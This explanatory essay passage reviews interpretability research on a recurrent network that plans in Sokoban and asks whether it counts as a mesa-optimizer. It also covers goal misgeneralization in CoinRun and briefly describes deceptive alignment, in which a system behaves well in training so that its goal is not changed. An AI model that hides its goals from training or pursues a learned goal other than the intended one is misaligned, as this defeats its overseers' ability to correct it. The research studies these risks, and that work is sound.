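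It is also unclear whether the network gives each plan a value. In 2024, the group trained probes to predict the output of the critic, which estimates future reward. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's estimates. Probes that read single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. Averaging each channel over the board preserved almost all the information, so the critic's estimate is probably based on a rough count of the squares the agent still has to cross. That count would give a value only for the current plan.

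Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the strength of a route's activation serves as its value. Obstacles lower it, the kernels spread it along the route, and the network chooses the strongest direction. This explains well how the network rejects impossible routes, but it explains less well how the network ranks possible ones, because a route's strength also depends on how straight it is and on small differences between the kernels for different directions. In the two-route level, "down" is strongest because of its kernels, not because it leads to a better outcome. In their 2026 conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues credit the network with "sort of a value function". The title of the 2025 version named a transition model and a value function, while the published abstract claims part of a transition model and calls the algorithm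 "planning-like".

The 2024 study also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the positions that seem to lie on the shortest solutions. If the network searched in a similar way, levels that require A* to examine more positions should also require more thinking steps, but the relation was weak. This is evidence against a close resemblance to A*, but not against search in general. A* examines positions of the whole board, so there is no reason to expect the same levels to be hard for a procedure that extends routes for single boxes.

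*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network from the same line of research, which FAR.AI trained in 2023 on mazes with only one route between any two points. Judging by its outputs, the network spreads negative values from the dead ends until only the correct route remains. It can solve the maze by elimination alone because it never has to compare two workable routes. The DRC's backtracking is similar, but Sokoban often allows several routes for a box, and the winner-takes-all mechanism chooses between them.

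The DRC therefore meets the 2024 definition for the routes of single boxes, if activation strength counts as a value. Nobody has shown that it compares alternative solutions to a whole level, as a conventional Sokoban solver does.

### Large boards and unexplained behaviour

A route's activation fades as the route gets longer. This hardly matters on the 10×10 training boards, but on larger boards a plan can fade out after 10 to 15 squares.

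The network's final block accepts only one board size, so the group tested larger boards by replacing it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The probe matched the original block's choice about 78% of the time on medium levels. In a public collection, the network with this probe solved 221 of the 486 levels that were no larger than the training boards, and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The group also built zig-zag levels, where the agent must push boxes up and down a series of lanes. The network solved these on boards up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. A conventional search program would take longer on a larger board, but its record of a route would not fade.

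If fading is the problem, strengthening the connections that maintain the plan should help. The team multiplied the recurrent kernels, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the equation above, by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, which it had previously failed at 30×30. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The success at 1.2 is good evidence for the account of plan extension, because the team used that account to identify the cause of a failure and fix it without retraining.

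Other behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first to save walking, and the team does not know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan, sometimes a worse one. Plans also tend to extend towards boxes and targets that are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, which the known kernels don't explain.

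The 21 unlabelled channels may explain part of what is still unknown, and they seem to matter more on difficult levels. The team tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board, then added the agent's and boxes' future moves as inputs. This raised the average correlation from 21% to 66% for the box-movement channels and from 16% to 40% for the unlabelled channels, so the unlabelled channels probably hold some information about the plan as well.

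### Other training runs

The team trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels, along with forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are approximate. On the original network, they matched the manual box and agent labels with an F1 score of only 74%. Still, the procedure does not seem to be specific to one training run. All five networks share an architecture whose memory is laid out like the board, so the results are weak evidence about what a different kind of network would learn.

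Saved copies of the original network show when the selection mechanism appeared. For each copy, the team measured the average weight $s$ that connects a direction to itself and the average weight $c$ that connects it to other directions, then calculated

$$\frac{s-c}{|s|+|c|}.$$

The measure is 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, the winner-takes-all pattern. It rose from about −1 to 1 by 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the 2 billion total. It reaches 1 once the signs are right, even if the weights are still tiny, and the weights kept growing for the rest of training. The timing fits what Bush and colleagues found in the network they trained, where readable plans also appeared early.

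## Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Learned search matters to AI safety researchers because a network that learns to search for good plans must contain some standard for judging them, and its designers do not set that standard directly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called such a network a mesa-optimizer and explained why its goal might differ from the one it was trained on. FAR.AI considers its Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer.

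### Training objective and learned objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well in training. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Proving that a network meets this definition requires evidence from its internal workings, not just good play, so the definition is much stricter than DeepMind's behavioural standard for planning.

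When a trained network is itself an optimizer, there are two objectives. The base objective is the one that training uses, usually expected reward in reinforcement learning. The mesa-objective is the one that the network uses in its own search. If θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, the two are related by

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

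Training scores only the policy that the network's search produces, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks get the same score. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Nobody could tell which by watching it in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent would go to different places depending on which goal it had learned.

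### Conditions that favour learned optimization

The 2019 paper also lists features of a task and a network that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. Sokoban and the DRC have most of the features that favour mesa-optimizers.

| Feature | Expected effect on mesa-optimization | Sokoban and FAR.AI's DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied situations | Favours | 900,000 training levels |
| Pressure towards compact solutions | Favours | 1.28 million weights, with the same kernels on every square |
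| Memory between steps | Favours | Yes |
| Humans whose behaviour must be predicted | Favours | None |
| Search already built in | Disfavours | None |
| Limits on computing time | Disfavours | Nine layers per move, and a penalty for every extra move |

The argument about variety comes with a simple model. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount $P$ of optimization to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the range of remaining policies. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

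$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f$ is smooth and each further bit of search takes more training than the one before, this total is greatest where $f'(x) = N$, the point at which one more bit of search would take $N$ bits of training. The more varied the environment, the more search the network should do itself.

$N$ is hard to estimate in Sokoban. No two levels have the same solution, but they share many local patterns, and even a network with no memory can solve most of the easy ones. The model gives a reason to expect some search in the DRC, but not an estimate of how much. Hubinger and colleagues offered these conditions as hypotheses and expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, the year DeepMind published the DRC.

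### FAR.AI's claim

FAR.AI already called the network a mesa-optimizer when it released its trained copy in July 2024. The evidence then was mostly behavioural, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged in the announcement that the details of the planning process "remain mysterious". After studying the weights, they concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers do exist. In their 2026 conference slides, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

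The word "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from an earlier candidate mesa-optimizer, the transformer, which is the type of network behind language models. Another group had argued that transformers learn to fit a linear equation to examples in their input, and so minimize the error of the fit. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this "hardly agentic behavior". The DRC takes actions in an environment over many steps.

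A mesa-optimizer must have both a search process and an objective. The weights provide reasonable evidence that the network searches over the routes of single boxes. The evidence for a learned objective is weaker, because it depends on treating the strength of a route's activation as that route's value.

If activation strength is the network's measure of value, it differs from the training reward. FAR.AI's training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a short solution earned more than a long one, but Taufeeque and colleagues report that the values in the path channels do not reflect the length of a plan. The critic's estimate of future reward probably does reflect length. However, that estimate is an output of the network's final block and does not feed back into the layers that choose routes, so it cannot be the objective of the search while the agent is playing.

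### The longer-route experiment

The network usually finds the shortest route for a box, so the team designed a test to separate short routes from routes that the network completes quickly. They built a level where a box could reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. Before the first move, they wrote all but the last two squares of each route into the network's memory.

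The network completed both routes, then kept the longer one and deleted the shorter. The longer route had reached the target with a stronger activation because the kernels that extend a route in a straight line had carried it there. When the team repeated the test with three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter route.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network values finding a valid plan quickly more than finding a short one, a mismatch with the training reward that they call benign. In normal play the two goals nearly always lead to the same route, because the network usually completes a route of 7 squares before one of 13. Even in the artificial case, the shorter route would earn slightly more reward. Six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6, not counting any difference in the walking between pushes, while finishing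 the level adds 10.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it shows the network has an objective. Breadth-first search examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without scoring routes by length. If a programmer started it with a long route almost finished, it might well return that route, but nobody would conclude that it valued long routes. The DRC's tendency to choose short routes may likewise be a side effect of how activation spreads. The tie-break looks even less like a preference, since it depended on the straight-line kernels having larger weights than the turn kernels.

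Hubinger and colleagues expect training to give mesa-optimizers substitutes for the base objective, because these save computation. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on genes but gave them a dislike of pain, so a child doesn't need to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing. One reply is that keeping the first route to reach the target could be a similar substitute for keeping the shortest. This is a fair description of what training achieved, but it doesn't show that the network represents the substitute as a goal. The experiment is good evidence that length plays no direct part in the choice between routes. It is much weaker evidence about what the network's objective is, if it has one, especially since it used only one level and a memory state that would rarely arise in play.

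### Where the objective is represented

The definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and one is hard to identify in the DRC. Some channels mark the targets, but no part of the network calculates a score for a finished route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's value as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment". Activation passes back and forth along the route until it settles, and each layer has its own version of both the plan and its value.

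In defence of their claim, they list four components of a conventional search algorithm and look for a counterpart to each in the network:

- a representation of states
- a transition model, which gives the states that an action can lead to
- a heuristic, which decides where to search next
- a value function, which chooses the final plan.

In a chess program, the search and the value function are separate pieces of code, so a programmer could make the program play to lose by replacing only the value function. In the DRC, the same activations record a route and determine how it grows and whether it is kept. The network tends to find short routes because of the kernels that extend them, so changing that tendency would probably damage the planning as well.

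Whether this disqualifies the network depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly". Researchers can measure the activations, which determine the route the network selects, and that may be explicit enough. If the word requires an objective that researchers could identify and edit separately from the search, nobody has yet found one in the DRC. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it would be hard to judge whether a given network was an optimizer, because there was no general and precise definition of one.

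It is also uncertain whether the objective concerns the whole level or individual boxes. The training reward is mostly for completing the level, but the search researchers found in the weights connects one box at a time to a target. If the network has a mesa-objective, the best-supported candidate is finding each box an unobstructed route to a target, which usually leads to completing the level.

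### A procedure for one puzzle

Even if the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, it may be too limited to tell us much about dangerous ones. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. The DRC's procedure is specific to Sokoban, because its kernels encode what happens when an agent pushes a box on a grid.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer can be loose enough to include FAR.AI's earlier maze network, which works by filling in dead ends. FAR.AI trained it on correct paths through 9×9 mazes, without any reward, and then ran it on a 33×33 maze. The researcher who trained it thought it was technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals was too narrow to be useful for studying more capable optimizers. The DRC is a better example, partly because it learned from reward, but its range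 of goals is not obviously much wider.

The DRC is even further from the worst case in the 2019 paper, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because it has worked out that bad behaviour would lead training to change its goal. It would need to have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand to some degree that training is selecting it, and expect the selection to end. The DRC's only input is a picture of a Sokoban board, and none of the studies found anything resembling these abilities.

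FAR.AI calls the network a "model organism", a term from biology for a simple species that researchers study to understand more complicated ones. In the 2026 slides, the group says it aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. A small puzzle is a sensible place to start, because the researchers know the rules and can check their interpretation against the agent's moves. But methods that rely on the DRC's board-shaped memory may not work on other networks.

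### Wrong goals without learned search

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even if no one has found search inside it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games and then changed the levels. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

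Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A third agent was trained to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. It kept collecting keys when it already had more than it could use.

In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it is acting capably towards something else. Their formal test uses only the agent's behaviour to compare two explanations, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed policy that was not optimized for anything. They state that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not address whether the agents were mesa-optimizers. The experiments do show that researchers can detect a wrong goal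 without determining whether the agent uses internal search.

Search could still make a wrong goal more harmful. *Goal Misgeneralization* used agents with no built-in planning procedure, whereas *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts their reward. Predicting effects more accurately normally helps such an agent in unfamiliar situations, but if its reward model is biased, that accuracy may only help it plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

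The CoinRun experiments also found a mismatch between actor and critic, similar to the one in the DRC. The CoinRun critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level. When the team made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. In the DRC, the critic's estimate seems to reflect the length of the plan, while the choice of route does not. A critic's value estimates are therefore not a reliable guide to what the agent is pursuing.

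So far, the DRC has not clearly shown goal misgeneralization. On large boards it fails because its plans fade, which is a loss of ability. In the longer-route experiment, the route it kept would still bring the box to the target, for slightly less reward.

### Chess networks and language models

Evidence of planning in other kinds of network is less complete. Taufeeque and colleagues cite work by other groups that found signs of looking a few moves ahead in superhuman chess networks, and signs that language models represent later words in advance when they write poetry or solve simple block-stacking problems. These studies explain particular mechanisms, not a whole planning procedure, and *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a direct reply to one of the papers, disputes the chess result. Unlike the DRC, language models first learn by predicting text, much of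 it by people who had planned what they were writing. A model could learn to represent a coming rhyme because this helps it predict the next line, without ever being rewarded for reaching a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.
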